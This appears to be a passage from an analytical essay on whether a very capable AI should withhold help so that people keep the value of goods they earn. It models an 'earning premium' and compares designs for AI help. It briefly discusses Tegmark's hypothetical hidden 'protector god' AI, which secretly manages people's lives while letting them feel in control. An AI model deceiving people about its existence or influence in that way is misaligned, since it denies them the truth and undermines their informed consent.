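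4. The wish to be needed is doubtful. Unpaid work appealed to refugees who had little else to do, and a nurse who likes being useful wouldn't, on reflection, want people to fall ill for her sake.
5. The wish to look hardworking would probably fade if everyone reflected together, though one person reflecting alone would have reason to keep it.
6. The extra value people put on an object because they toiled over it is fragile wherever it comes from overrating the object. Fondness for something with a personal history could remain.
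7. The wish to keep medicine, food and housework at today's level of help looks the least robust. It fails both reversal tests, and the people who hold it seldom want to go back to an earlier level.

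## Estimating how much less help, good by good

A preference can survive reflection and still be too weak to change what someone chooses. A man who, on reflection, would rather mend his own roof may still call a roofer if his repairs leak. How much less help he wants depends on how much he values having done the work himself, how well he would do it alone, and how much trouble it would be.

### How good your own effort has to be

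The model below combines these considerations. It is an illustration made for this report, not a standard result from economics, and most of its inputs are guesses.

Suppose a good is worth 1 to a person if an AI supplies it. Let *a* be what the good would be worth if the person produced it, before counting any value in having earned it. Let *p* be the earning premium as a share of *a*, and let *c* be the net burden of the effort, which is the boredom and lost time minus any enjoyment. Doing it oneself is better when

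*a(1 + p) − c > 1*

so *a* has to be greater than *(1 + c)/(1 + p)*.

Suppose Hanna can make a table that she would like 90 per cent as much as the AI's, and she puts a 15 per cent premium on having made it. Her table is then worth 0.9 × 1.15, or 1.035 times as much as the AI's. If the work is a slight nuisance, with *c* at 0.05, the total falls to 0.985 and she should take the AI's table. If she enjoys carpentry a little more than she minds it, *c* might be −0.05, which raises the total to 1.085, and she should make her own.

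Experiments often report the share of an outcome that people gave up, which is not quite the same as *p*. Someone who gives up a share *g* to keep control treats 1 − *g* with control as equal to 1 without it. So (1 − *g*)(1 + *p*) = 1, which gives

*p = g/(1 − g)*

Owens and colleagues found that the average participant would give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings to bet on themselves. Giving up 15 per cent corresponds to a premium, *p*, of about 0.18. If the effort is no burden, a person's own result then has to be at least 0.85 times as good as the AI's. Students bid 63 per cent more for boxes they had assembled, so *p* is 0.63 and the threshold falls to 1/1.63, or about 0.61.

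The Talmud contains a much more extreme value. A man is looking after someone else's grain, and it starts to spoil. If he sells it now, the money will buy nine kav of grain (a kav is a little over a liter). If he does nothing, one kav of the original grain will be left. The Sages ruled that he should leave it alone, according to Ohr Somayach's *Rodent Rascals*, because an owner would prefer one kav of his own to nine of somebody else's. The medieval commentator Rashi explained that the grain is especially dear to the owner because he toiled to grow it, according to Ohr Somayach's *Bava Metzia 37-43*.

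If one kav of your own is worth nine of another's, *p* is 8 and the threshold is about 0.11. Nobody measured this ratio, and the same page of the Talmud calls the saying an exaggeration. The owner has finished his work by the time the grain spoils, so the saying doesn't show whether he would choose to do the work for that one kav. But the keeper's position is much like an AI's, since he has to act on what an absent person would want.

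| Source of the premium | *p* | Threshold if *c* = 0 | Threshold if *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up 8% to bet on oneself | 0.09 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Giving up 15% to bet on oneself | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| A box one has assembled | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| One kav of one's own for nine of another's | 8 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Even a small burden can cancel a small premium. In the first row, a burden of 0.1 means that people should do the job themselves only if they would do it better than the AI.

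People also differ widely around these averages. Most of the participants whose choices Owens and colleagues could interpret had no premium, so their threshold is 1. The 18 who paid to rely on themselves would give up about $3 when the average bet was worth about $8, which puts their threshold near 0.62. An AI that held back by the average amount would withhold too much help from most of these people and too little from the rest.

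The estimate also depends on how the premium is measured. Bartling and colleagues put the premium for keeping a decision at 16.7 per cent, based on what participants themselves thought the lotteries were worth. Comparing average payouts instead gives only 7.1 per cent for the same choices, which raises the threshold from 0.86 to 0.93. Ninety-one per cent of these decision-makers would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their own payments. This is hard to reconcile with the people in London who gave up money to make blind guesses, but it suggests that control without any judgment may be worth very little to many people.

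### When the AI is much better

All but the last of these premiums are modest, and an AI could be much better than a person. With no burden, a person needs a premium of 1/*a* − 1 to prefer their own effort. Suppose someone's own effort always produces a result worth 50, while the AI improves.

| Value of the AI's result | *a* | Premium needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.83 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 100% |
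| 500 | 0.1 | 900% |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 9,900% |

Someone with a 63 per cent premium would refuse the first AI's help and accept the second's, even though their values stay the same. Even the Talmudic farmer would accept the help in the third row. So how much less help people want depends partly on how good the help is, and that reduction should shrink as the AI improves.

But the gap in value may be much smaller than the gap in ability. An AI might bake ten thousand loaves while you bake one, but you only want one for breakfast. If yours is nearly as tasty, *a* could be 0.9. People soon have as much as they can use of many household goods, so a very able AI may not be worth much more to them than a fairly able one. In medicine, though, greater ability keeps adding value until nobody is ill.

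### The piano and the novel

An AI might give a person the skill to play a sonata, though it can't give them the act of playing it. Suppose Yusuf would value a concert pianist's skill at 1, and ten years of practice would get him a skill worth 0.6. He likes practicing, so *c* is −0.2. With a premium of 0.18, practicing is worth about 0.91 to him, less than the 1 he would get from the AI, so he should accept the skill. The premium would have to be at least 0.33 for him to refuse it.

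If Yusuf enjoyed practice twice as much, with *c* at −0.4, the two routes would be equally good without any premium. For hobbies, enjoyment may be a stronger reason to do things oneself than any value in having earned the result. An AI could also easily respect that reason, since Yusuf could accept the skill and spend his evenings on harder pieces.

A novel is different because Ines, the writer from the discussion of Nozick's machines, doesn't have to choose between her book and the AI's. She can read its novel and write her own. Writing is worth it for her if

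*1 + a(1 + p) − c > 1*

which means that *a* only has to exceed *c*/(1 + *p*). If the work is a fairly heavy burden of 0.2 and her premium is 0.18, the threshold is 0.17. She should write the book even if she thinks it only a fifth as good as the AI's.

She may not feel that way if nobody reads it. Readers have limited time, and if they spend it on the AI's novels, her own might be worth 0.1 to her instead of 0.5. She would then have a reason to want the AI to publish less. But readers would have to give up books they like better, and they get no premium for her having written her own.

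### Who governs the town

A town can't have two governments running the same roads, so residents have to choose between running them themselves and having an AI do it. Everyone uses the roads, but the benefits of self-government go mainly to residents who take part.

Let *s* be the share of residents who take part and get the premium. If the work is no burden and everyone counts equally, the town as a whole does better by governing itself when

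*a(1 + sp) > 1*

Suppose 2,000 of a town's 10,000 residents take part in running it, and each has a premium of 0.18. These 2,000 would accept a town run 85 per cent as well as the AI could run it. Across all 10,000 residents, the gains from keeping control match or exceed the losses only if the town is run at least about 97 per cent as well. If the residents manage 90 per cent, the 2,000 gain about 0.06 each, or 124 in total, and the other 8,000 lose 0.1 each, or 800 in total.

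Residents who never go to a meeting might still value living in a town that governs itself, which would raise *s*. But someone with one vote in several thousand has much less control than a participant deciding alone in a laboratory, so *p* may be lower. People may also care less about keeping control when their neighbors lose something as a result. Bartling and colleagues found that people value decision rights less when interests conflict, and suggest that decisions that leave somebody else worse off are unpleasant to make. Some political scientists hold that power exists only where interests conflict, which might have suggested the opposite result.

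In the same experiment, participants valued deciding for themselves more when the other person's interests were close to their own. If this carries over to AI, people would be at least as reluctant to hand decisions to a well-meaning AI as to any other helper.

A town also makes many kinds of decision. An AI would probably run the drains far better than a committee, so *a* is low and few residents would insist on doing it themselves. But whether to turn a field into a park or a market is partly a matter of taste. On questions like this, the residents may come close to the best answer, and even a small premium could be enough to favor letting them decide.

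How the AI governs also matters. *Free to Optimize* begins with the rule that courts should follow earlier decisions. Yudkowsky had thought this rule was mere respect for the past until he learned that predictable law lets people plan their lives around it. A shopkeeper would have more room to shape her own future in a town that an AI ran under a few settled rules than in one where it adjusted her rent every month to keep her profits steady.

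### The price of a later cure

In the case of disease, everyone else vastly outnumbers the people who do the work. Suppose a million people do cancer research, in a world of about 8 billion. Even if each of them had the Talmudic premium of 8, *sp* would be only 0.001. For the world as a whole to prefer human research, it would have to be 99.9 per cent as good as the AI's.

This still understates the problem, because some people would die, rather than everybody having a slightly worse life. *Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026), from IARC, the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), estimates that 9.8 million people died of cancer in 2024, or more than 26,000 a day (WHO, 2026). If an AI could cure cancer now and waited a year so that people could find the cure themselves, nearly ten people could die for each of the million researchers. At the 2024 rate, about 49 million people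 would die during a five-year delay.

The true toll would be somewhat lower, because a cure wouldn't reach everyone at once. WHO reports that in poorer countries, the 20 most important cancer medicines are available only 9 to 54 per cent of the time. If the new cure saved half the people who now die, a year's delay would mean 4.9 million more deaths. Some of the people it saved would also be old and soon die of something else. But the toll of waiting is rising. *IARC releases GLOBOCAN 2024* (2026), from UICC, a federation of cancer organizations, gives a projection of 17.5 million cancer deaths a year by 2050 if current trends continue, or about 48,000 a day.

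A researcher may not even want the delay for her own sake. Yudkowsky wrote in *Free to Optimize* that he wouldn't care whether he or an AI cured cancer, and many cancer researchers probably feel the same. Someone who has watched patients die may enjoy her work enormously and still not want to prolong it if that means more patients die.

### Feeding people in a famine

In a famine, the people with the most at stake can't choose how well they do alone. Unlike the man in the Talmud, who had one kav left, a farmer whose harvest has failed completely has no grain of his own, so *a* is 0 and *a(1 + p)* is still 0 however much he would have valued that grain.

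The remaining question is who should bring the food. Suppose an AI could feed a district of 100,000 people within a week, while a committee of 200 local volunteers would take four weeks. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which UN agencies use to grade hunger, includes at least two deaths a day for every 10,000 people among its criteria for famine. At that rate, 20 people in the district would die each day. If the volunteers brought the food, they would have the satisfaction of saving their neighbors, but up to 420 more people would die during the extra three weeks.

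Once people have enough to eat, most farmers would presumably want to grow food again, and a farmer's own harvest might be worth nearly as much to him as delivered grain. The AI could then do more good by supplying seed and repairing wells than by sending flour forever, though a farmer would have reason to refuse the flour only after he could do without it.

### How far laboratory premiums stretch

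The weakest step in all these estimates is applying premiums from small experiments to large parts of people's lives. The 63 per cent premium on storage boxes came to 30 cents. For a house that costs $300,000, having built it is worth $189,000 if the percentage carries over, but only 30 cents if the dollar amount does.

When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payments in their games, the value people put on keeping the decision roughly doubled too. This is some evidence for using a percentage, and it is why the model multiplies *a* by the premium instead of adding a fixed amount. But getting from a 48-cent box to a $300,000 house takes about 19 doublings, and the experiment tested only one, with a different kind of good.

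The premium could be smaller outside the laboratory, where the stakes can be higher. A student might happily risk a dollar on her own quiz answer but hire an expert for anything that could ruin her. The premium could also be larger, because someone who cares little about assembling a box may care a great deal about raising her children or choosing her career. These are larger parts of who she is than anything tested in the laboratory.

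Sometimes the formula gives no sensible answer. Two thirds of the refugees who had a job in Hussam and colleagues' experiment agreed to go on working for no pay. Giving up all their pay makes *g* equal to 1 and *p* infinite. They didn't value earning money infinitely, so they must have wanted something from the work that had little to do with how much they earned. A fixed benefit from working, such as company or something to do, would fit their choice better than a percentage.

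The model also assumes that the AI can supply the good. The AI can't give someone the experience of having climbed a mountain, so there is no AI version to set at 1 and no threshold to calculate.

The 63 per cent is probably too high for an idealized preference, because the students may have overrated their boxes. Taking the laboratory studies together, a premium of 10 to 20 per cent seems a reasonable guess for ordinary goods that people make or decide about for themselves. With no net burden, that gives a threshold between about 0.83 and 0.91. The guessed premium could easily be wrong for any one person, and it may be far too low for goods that people have built their lives around.

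### Help that adds to what people earn

So far, the AI's help has mostly taken the place of a person's own effort. A lump sum that people get whatever they do, like the million dollars in Yudkowsky's example, leaves their effort in place. If the gift is worth *L*, a person who also works ends up with

*L + a(1 + p) − c*

Suppose *a* is 0.5, the work is no burden, and the AI gives a lump sum worth another 0.5.

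| Premium | Own effort alone | Own effort plus the lump sum | AI does it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.18 | 0.59 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 0.63 | 0.82 | 1.32 | 1 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1 |

The lump sum adds 0.5 in every row. Somebody with the Talmudic premium would hate to have the AI do everything, but the lump sum would still make them better off. A high premium is therefore a reason to change the kind of help, but not necessarily to reduce the amount. This result depends on people still caring about what they earn after they receive the lump sum, and a very large one might make them care less.

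Help that makes people more capable does even better. If an AI teacher raises *a* by 0.2, the pupil gains 0.2 × (1 + *p*), as long as she still thinks of the result as her own. The gain is about 0.24 with a premium *p* of 0.18, and 1.8 with a premium of 8. So the people who care most about earning things may want more of this help than anyone else.

A small part in the work may be enough to make it feel like one's own. Norton and colleagues describe how American housewives resisted the instant cake mixes of the 1950s, which made baking seem too easy. More people used the mixes after manufacturers changed the recipe so that the cook had to add an egg, though there were probably other reasons too. Similarly, according to *Don't patronize me!*, an experiment on preferences for authorship, people refuse to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can have some small effect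 on the prediction.

Suppose a person's small changes lower the quality of the AI's result from 1 to 0.98 but preserve half of a premium of 0.18. The result is then worth 0.98 × 1.09, or about 1.07. That is better than having the AI do everything, and better than working alone unless the person is at least 91 per cent as good as the AI.

It's unclear whether people would keep half the premium on reflection. A cook who learned that the manufacturer had left the egg out of the mix to make her feel useful might stop thinking of the cake as hers. But if she had chosen the flavor and whom to bake it for, learning this would give her no reason to change her mind.

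## Whether the AI must withhold help or only let people decline it

The simplest policy is for the AI to offer all the help it can and let people refuse it. A man who wants to build his own house can do so, while his neighbor can have the AI build one within days. Nobody has to work out what humanity as a whole would want, and one person's refusal doesn't deprive anyone else of help.

An extra option usually can't hurt. If an AI offers to build a man a house, and the house he would build himself is worth *x* to him while the AI's is worth 1, he can choose whichever is worth more. The offer can leave him worse off only if it makes his own house mean less to him, tempts him into a choice he regrets, or helps somebody else at his expense.

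### When help is a word away

Even people who refuse an AI's help may find that its availability makes their efforts pointless. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, calls a world in which no practical purpose needs human effort "post-instrumental". Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains why Bostrom thinks this goes deeper than losing one's job. If machines did only the paid work, people could still get fit, learn things and look after their gardens, and Bostrom thinks a good culture of leisure would let them cope. But tiny robots might also get people fit while they slept, and brain editing might teach them Japanese without lessons. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and the loss of reasons to do even these other things "deep redundancy".

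In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he compared necessary tasks to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. He wondered whether people would become "contented pleasure blobs" without rent to pay or teeth to brush.

Bostrom thinks a good deal of purpose would remain. People could set themselves artificial goals, as in Suits's games. They could also get purposes from one another. If Ada cares about her brother, and he wants her to write the speech for his wedding herself, an AI can't satisfy him by writing a better one. Robots that performed a family's rituals wouldn't be keeping up the family's tradition. The Independent mentions another of his examples, a handmade gift for a loved one. He also expects people to notice subtler reasons for acting, such as honoring their ancestors, that urgent needs now hide.

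*Book Review*, an essay on *Deep Utopia* from the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds some of these purposes gimmicky. In one, a person pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a real difference. It would be kinder to talk the person out of the pledge. The wedding speech is more convincing, because Ada's brother wants it for his own reasons and not to keep her busy.

Bostrom admits that life in such a world would fall short on one leading theory of meaning, developed by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, which requires people to produce something of value. He asks why it shouldn't be enough to love the good things that already exist. Hammerton replies that Bostrom never explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against the pleasures that might make up for it. Without a way to weigh them, we can't say whether the loss would justify any restraint by the AI. Bostrom is optimistic,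 and told Clearer Thinking that getting rid of the bad things in life might be reason enough to want such a world.

Withholding help also probably wouldn't give people their purposes back. Suppose an AI could cure malaria but openly refused, so that doctors would have something to live for. Patients would need the doctors, but a doctor who knew the AI was holding back might do more good by pleading with it than by treating anyone. *Free to Optimize* makes the related point that people will pray to anything that resembles a god but don't ask gravity to ignore their airplanes, because they know it doesn't adapt to anyone's needs. An AI that could change its mind about malaria would invite prayer. The man building his own house has no reason to plead, since he can have help whenever he likes.

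### Promises to oneself

Constant access to help creates a different problem, because a person who wants to do without it has to keep declining it. Suppose a writer wants to finish a novel alone, but each day there is a 1 per cent chance that she gets stuck and asks the AI to fix the plot. Her chance of getting through a year without asking is 0.99 to the power of 365, or about 2.6 per cent.

How much this matters depends on whether a single lapse can be undone. A pianist who lets the AI play for an evening can practice again the next day, but someone who has seen the answer to a puzzle can't go back to not knowing it.

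Some people will restrict themselves in advance to avoid this kind of lapse. In a study published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 customers of a bank in the Philippines a savings account that they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, yet 28 per cent opened one. An AI could offer the writer something similar by promising not to touch her plot before June, even if she begs. But most of the customers turned the account down, so an AI that withheld help from everyone would restrict many people who didn't want to be restricted.

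A person's earlier wish to go without help shouldn't always override a later wish for it. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the usual rescue isn't available, for people who think that climbing Everest only counts if they could die. *Book Review* describes a hypothetical climber who falls into a crevasse in one of these zones and shouts that he regrets his choice. He could arrange a safe word beforehand, but then the climb would be less dangerous than he wanted. The essay leaves open whether zones without a safe word should be legal.

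When the writer asks for help with her novel, the AI could wait 48 hours, by which time she may have solved the problem or stopped caring about doing it alone. The climber would die during such a wait. Locks therefore suit goods that people can wait for, as long as emergency rescue stays available. Even after long reflection, a few climbers might want a mountain where nobody would come for them. A safe word that summons rescue would take away part of what they value, but it would save others who realized, once trapped in a crevasse, that they wanted to be rescued after all.

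### When a rival accepts

Suppose two composers enter the same competition, and both would rather write without the AI. The table shows how well each does, counting the chance of winning and the satisfaction of working alone.

| | Second composer declines help | Second composer accepts help |
|---|---|---|
| **First composer declines help** | 10 each | First gets 4, second gets 12 |
| **First composer accepts help** | First gets 12, second gets 4 | 6 each |

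The first composer does better by accepting help, whatever the second composer does. She gets 12 instead of 10 if he declines, and 6 instead of 4 if he accepts. He faces the same choice, so they both accept and get 6 each, although both would prefer the 10 each they would get if both declined. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Being free to decline doesn't solve it, because neither can decline for the other. A binding limit on both would leave each of them 4 better off.

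Rivals who meet often may manage without one. Suppose they compete every year, and each threatens to use the AI forever once the other has used it. Cheating gains a composer 2 this year and costs 4 in every later year. If *d* is how much next year counts compared with this one, honesty pays when

*10/(1 − d) ≥ 12 + 6d/(1 − d)*

which simplifies to *d ≥ 1/3*. Most people care about next year more than that. But the threat works only if each composer can tell when the other has cheated, and it would be hard to keep up among thousands of competitors.

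The AI could help composers decline its help together without withholding it from anyone else. It could refuse any composer who had chosen to sign an agreement, and tell the judges which composers hadn't signed.

Outsiders may lose from such an agreement. The two composers are worse off by a total of 8 when both accept help than when both decline. If the better music is worth more than 8 to their listeners, a limit helps the composers but does more harm than good overall. Two sprinters have a much stronger case for a limit than two surgeons, because nobody's health depends on a sprint.

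The case for requiring the AI to withhold help is strongest where people want to be ahead of each other. Bostrom's example in Clearer Thinking is two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. One has a yacht 200 meters long, the other builds one of 210, and the first adds 20 more to his own. No amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. Bostrom thinks this kind of rivalry helps explain why people work perhaps only 25 per cent less than they did almost a century ago, when John Maynard Keynes predicted that they would soon hardly need to work. An AI that built yachts for free would let the contest go on forever, so both men might welcome a limit on length.

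Sport would be harder to regulate. *Book Review* points out that if everyone had an engineered body, it would be hard even to define an unfair advantage, and winning might depend mostly on clever readings of the rules.

Discovery is harder still, because one person's request can take the chance away from everyone else. Suppose a thousand mathematicians agree not to ask the AI for a certain proof, but an engineer who needs the theorem to design a bridge asks for it and publishes it. The mathematicians have then lost the chance to find it first. A limit that protected them would also have to apply to the engineer, who never wanted one. The AI could perhaps satisfy both sides by checking that her bridge will stand without telling her the proof. The mathematicians would have a much weaker claim if patients were waiting for the result.

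### The bread of shame

Theologians have long asked why a God who could give people everything would hold back. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), the philosopher John Hick answered that God made the world as a place for "soul-making". He thought virtues people develop by facing real danger and temptation are worth more than the same virtues given ready-made. In a paradise where nothing could hurt anybody, people would have no use for courage and little for generosity. Hick also thought God stays hidden enough for people to come to him freely.

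The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that being responsible for other people is a great good, and that we have this responsibility only if we can let one another down. A girl looking after her little brother has less responsibility if their father is standing behind the door, ready to step in.

Moshe Chaim Luzzatto, an eighteenth-century Italian rabbi and mystic, came closest to the claim about earned goods. He taught that God wanted to give people a perfect good and had them earn it because an unearned good would be imperfect. Jewish writers call such a gift "bread of shame", because someone who eats another man's food is too embarrassed to look him in the face.

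Gifts from an AI might cause less embarrassment, since few people feel ashamed to enjoy sunshine or a public library. But Luzzatto's argument also rests on the idea that people who earn their good come to resemble God, who owes his goodness to nobody. Someone who doesn't believe in God would need another reason to think a good is better when you owe it to nobody.

All three were trying to explain a world that already contained much suffering, so they had a reason to look for value in that suffering. The reversal test applies to these arguments too, since few believers would ask for more malaria to help people develop more courage.

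Another objection is that the people who suffer never agreed to it. In Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan refuses to accept any final harmony that depends on the torture of even one child. A girl who dies of leukemia at three has had no time to develop courage, and if her nurses become more compassionate, they benefit from her suffering.

Hick answers that soul-making continues after death. Swinburne answers that God gave us our lives and so has rights over us that a stranger doesn't, provided each life is good on the whole. An AI could use neither answer, because it can't promise anyone an afterlife and isn't the source of anyone's existence. But it could ask people first, which a creator deciding whether to make them could not. An adult who believes illness would improve his soul could decline treatment, though he couldn't decline it for a three-year-old.

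### What each design costs

An AI that helped only when people fell below an emergency floor would leave most of life alone, but much would depend on where it set the floor. Arthritis might not count as an emergency, yet it can hurt someone every morning for thirty years. The AI would also make up any shortfall below the floor whatever people did, so a town that expects rescue from floods may build closer to the river. Denying beforehand that any rescue will come may not prevent this. *Free to Optimize* remarks that such denials didn't work very well for the central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke.

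Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that people might prefer a small set of universal background rules, something like laws of nature rather than legal regulations. Under the present rules, people age, grow weaker and die, which he called the opposite of what he would like. The new rules would be few enough to learn in a reasonable time and predictable enough to plan around. In 2009 he called a world with better rules and no "meddling gods" the least poisonous form of help he had yet thought of. Because the rules would be the same whatever people did, people's choices would have as much effect as they do with a lump sum.

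A fixed rule can't allow for everything. If a new law of nature stopped anyone from drowning in fresh water, a toddler who fell into the sea would still drown, even though the AI could have saved her. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* also doubted that the rules could be simple. People might want a rule that nobody drowns except by choice, but applying it would take enough intelligence to work out what each swimmer had chosen. People might then find themselves living under an intelligence that meddles in their lives, which the rules were meant to avoid.

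In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark describes a "protector god", an almost all-powerful AI that makes people happier but intervenes only in ways that let them keep feeling in control of their lives. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists, much like Hick's God. People wouldn't feel that effort was pointless because of help they didn't know about, and they couldn't be tempted to ask for it. But they would feel in control without knowing how much control they had. The AI would also have to let some preventable suffering continue, because too many lucky escapes would reveal its existence. People could agree to set up such an AI and then have it erase their memory of the agreement, but their children would not have agreed to it.

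Help on request avoids the deception, and AI companies already have to decide how it should work. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave. If someone asks Claude to fix one bug in a program, it should point out any others it notices but not necessarily fix them. It should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and consider their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic.

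Anthropic accepts people's reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. If she has said that she wants to become a better programmer, she may need a different kind of help. This standard comes close to using idealized preferences for everyday requests. It is hard to tell what someone would endorse, especially as people often give a thumbs-up to conversations that risk weakening their judgment. But Claude can ask whether she wants to learn or just needs working code, which she can answer in a few seconds.

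Askell and colleagues hope that many copies of Claude might help defeat diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia, and they count a failure to help as a real loss. They don't propose leaving large problems to people so that people can have the satisfaction of solving them.

An AI that helps only on request serves people badly if they can't ask or don't know what to ask for. A baby with meningitis can't request treatment, so somebody else has to decide for her. Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect reading of her wishes might not help, because a six-month-old may have no wish for what adults would call rescue.

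| Design | Could effort feel pointless? | Temptation to ask for help | Rivalry | Who may lose most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency floor | Mainly for people who prevent disasters | Only in a disaster | Rivals get no everyday advantage | People with slow, painful illnesses |
| Background rules | Less, since effort still changes results | None | The same rules apply to both rivals | Anyone in danger that the rules don't cover |
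| Hidden protector | Not while it stays hidden | None | It could secretly favor one rival | People who want to know the truth |
| Help on request | Yes, for some people | High without locks | Needs joint agreements | People who can't ask |

The designs can work together. An AI could stop plagues without waiting for a request, cure anyone who asked, treat children when their parents or doctors asked, and enforce the promises that writers and composers had made about their own work.

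### When people want different things

These designs offer little guidance for cases where helping one person spoils another's project. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed rules for combining people's wishes that go beyond counting votes. Under these rules, a strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak preference of 60 per cent, if the wishes of the 60 per cent also contradicted one another.

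He gave no formula, but a simple one shows how this could happen. It multiplies the percentage of people on each side by how strongly they feel, on a scale from 1 to 10, then subtracts the opponents' score from the supporters' score. The numbers below are invented.

| Proposal | Support | Opposition | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a plague | 95 × 5 = 475 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 470 |
| Publish every proof the AI can find | 60 × 1 = 60 | 10 × 7 = 70 | −10 |
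| Rebuild every town to a single plan | 20 × 5 = 100 | 80 × 3 = 240 | −140 |

The AI would stop the plague but leave the proofs and the towns alone. It would leave the proofs alone even if only one person in ten preferred to earn the good. It might leave the towns alone even if nobody had that preference, since people may disagree only about the plan, as they did about pizza toppings.

His rules also required less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity toward a particular future. Suppose steering requires a balance of at least 100. Even if all the mathematicians stopped opposing publication of the proofs, the lukewarm support of 60 would not be enough. An AI following these rules could therefore leave most of its abilities unused even if no one valued earned goods.

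Strong feelings can also count in favor of help. Suppose 5 per cent of people have a painful disease and want a cure with a strength of 10, while 30 per cent would mildly prefer human researchers to find it, with a strength of 1. The balance is 50 − 30, or 20 in favor of the cure. That would be too little if supplying a cure counts as steering, but it might be enough if it counts as preventing suffering. Many lives could depend on which description is right, and the rules don't settle that.

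Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky gave less weight to these rules. He wrote that he had confused designing a procedure for finding out what people want with describing a pleasant world to live in. The rules about agreement belonged mainly to the description. If the procedure used them, people might never agree strongly enough to replace whatever the programmers had started with. He was happy for people to have to compromise over ordinary rules, but not over the rules for making rules, since they would then have to compromise even on how to stop compromising. He left the original version in the paper to show that he was still working the problem out.

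So a small group that cares deeply about earned goods couldn't count on a veto. A large enough majority might rewrite the procedure, and Yudkowsky accepted that 80 per cent of humanity could conceivably vote to shut out the other 20. He also considered an AI that gave every individual their own wish, which is close to offering everything and letting people refuse. He thought this could make sense as a final arrangement but not as a starting point. People who began with a shared procedure could later decide to let everyone choose for themselves, but people who began with separate choices would have no shared procedure for correcting mistakes in how those choices affected one another.
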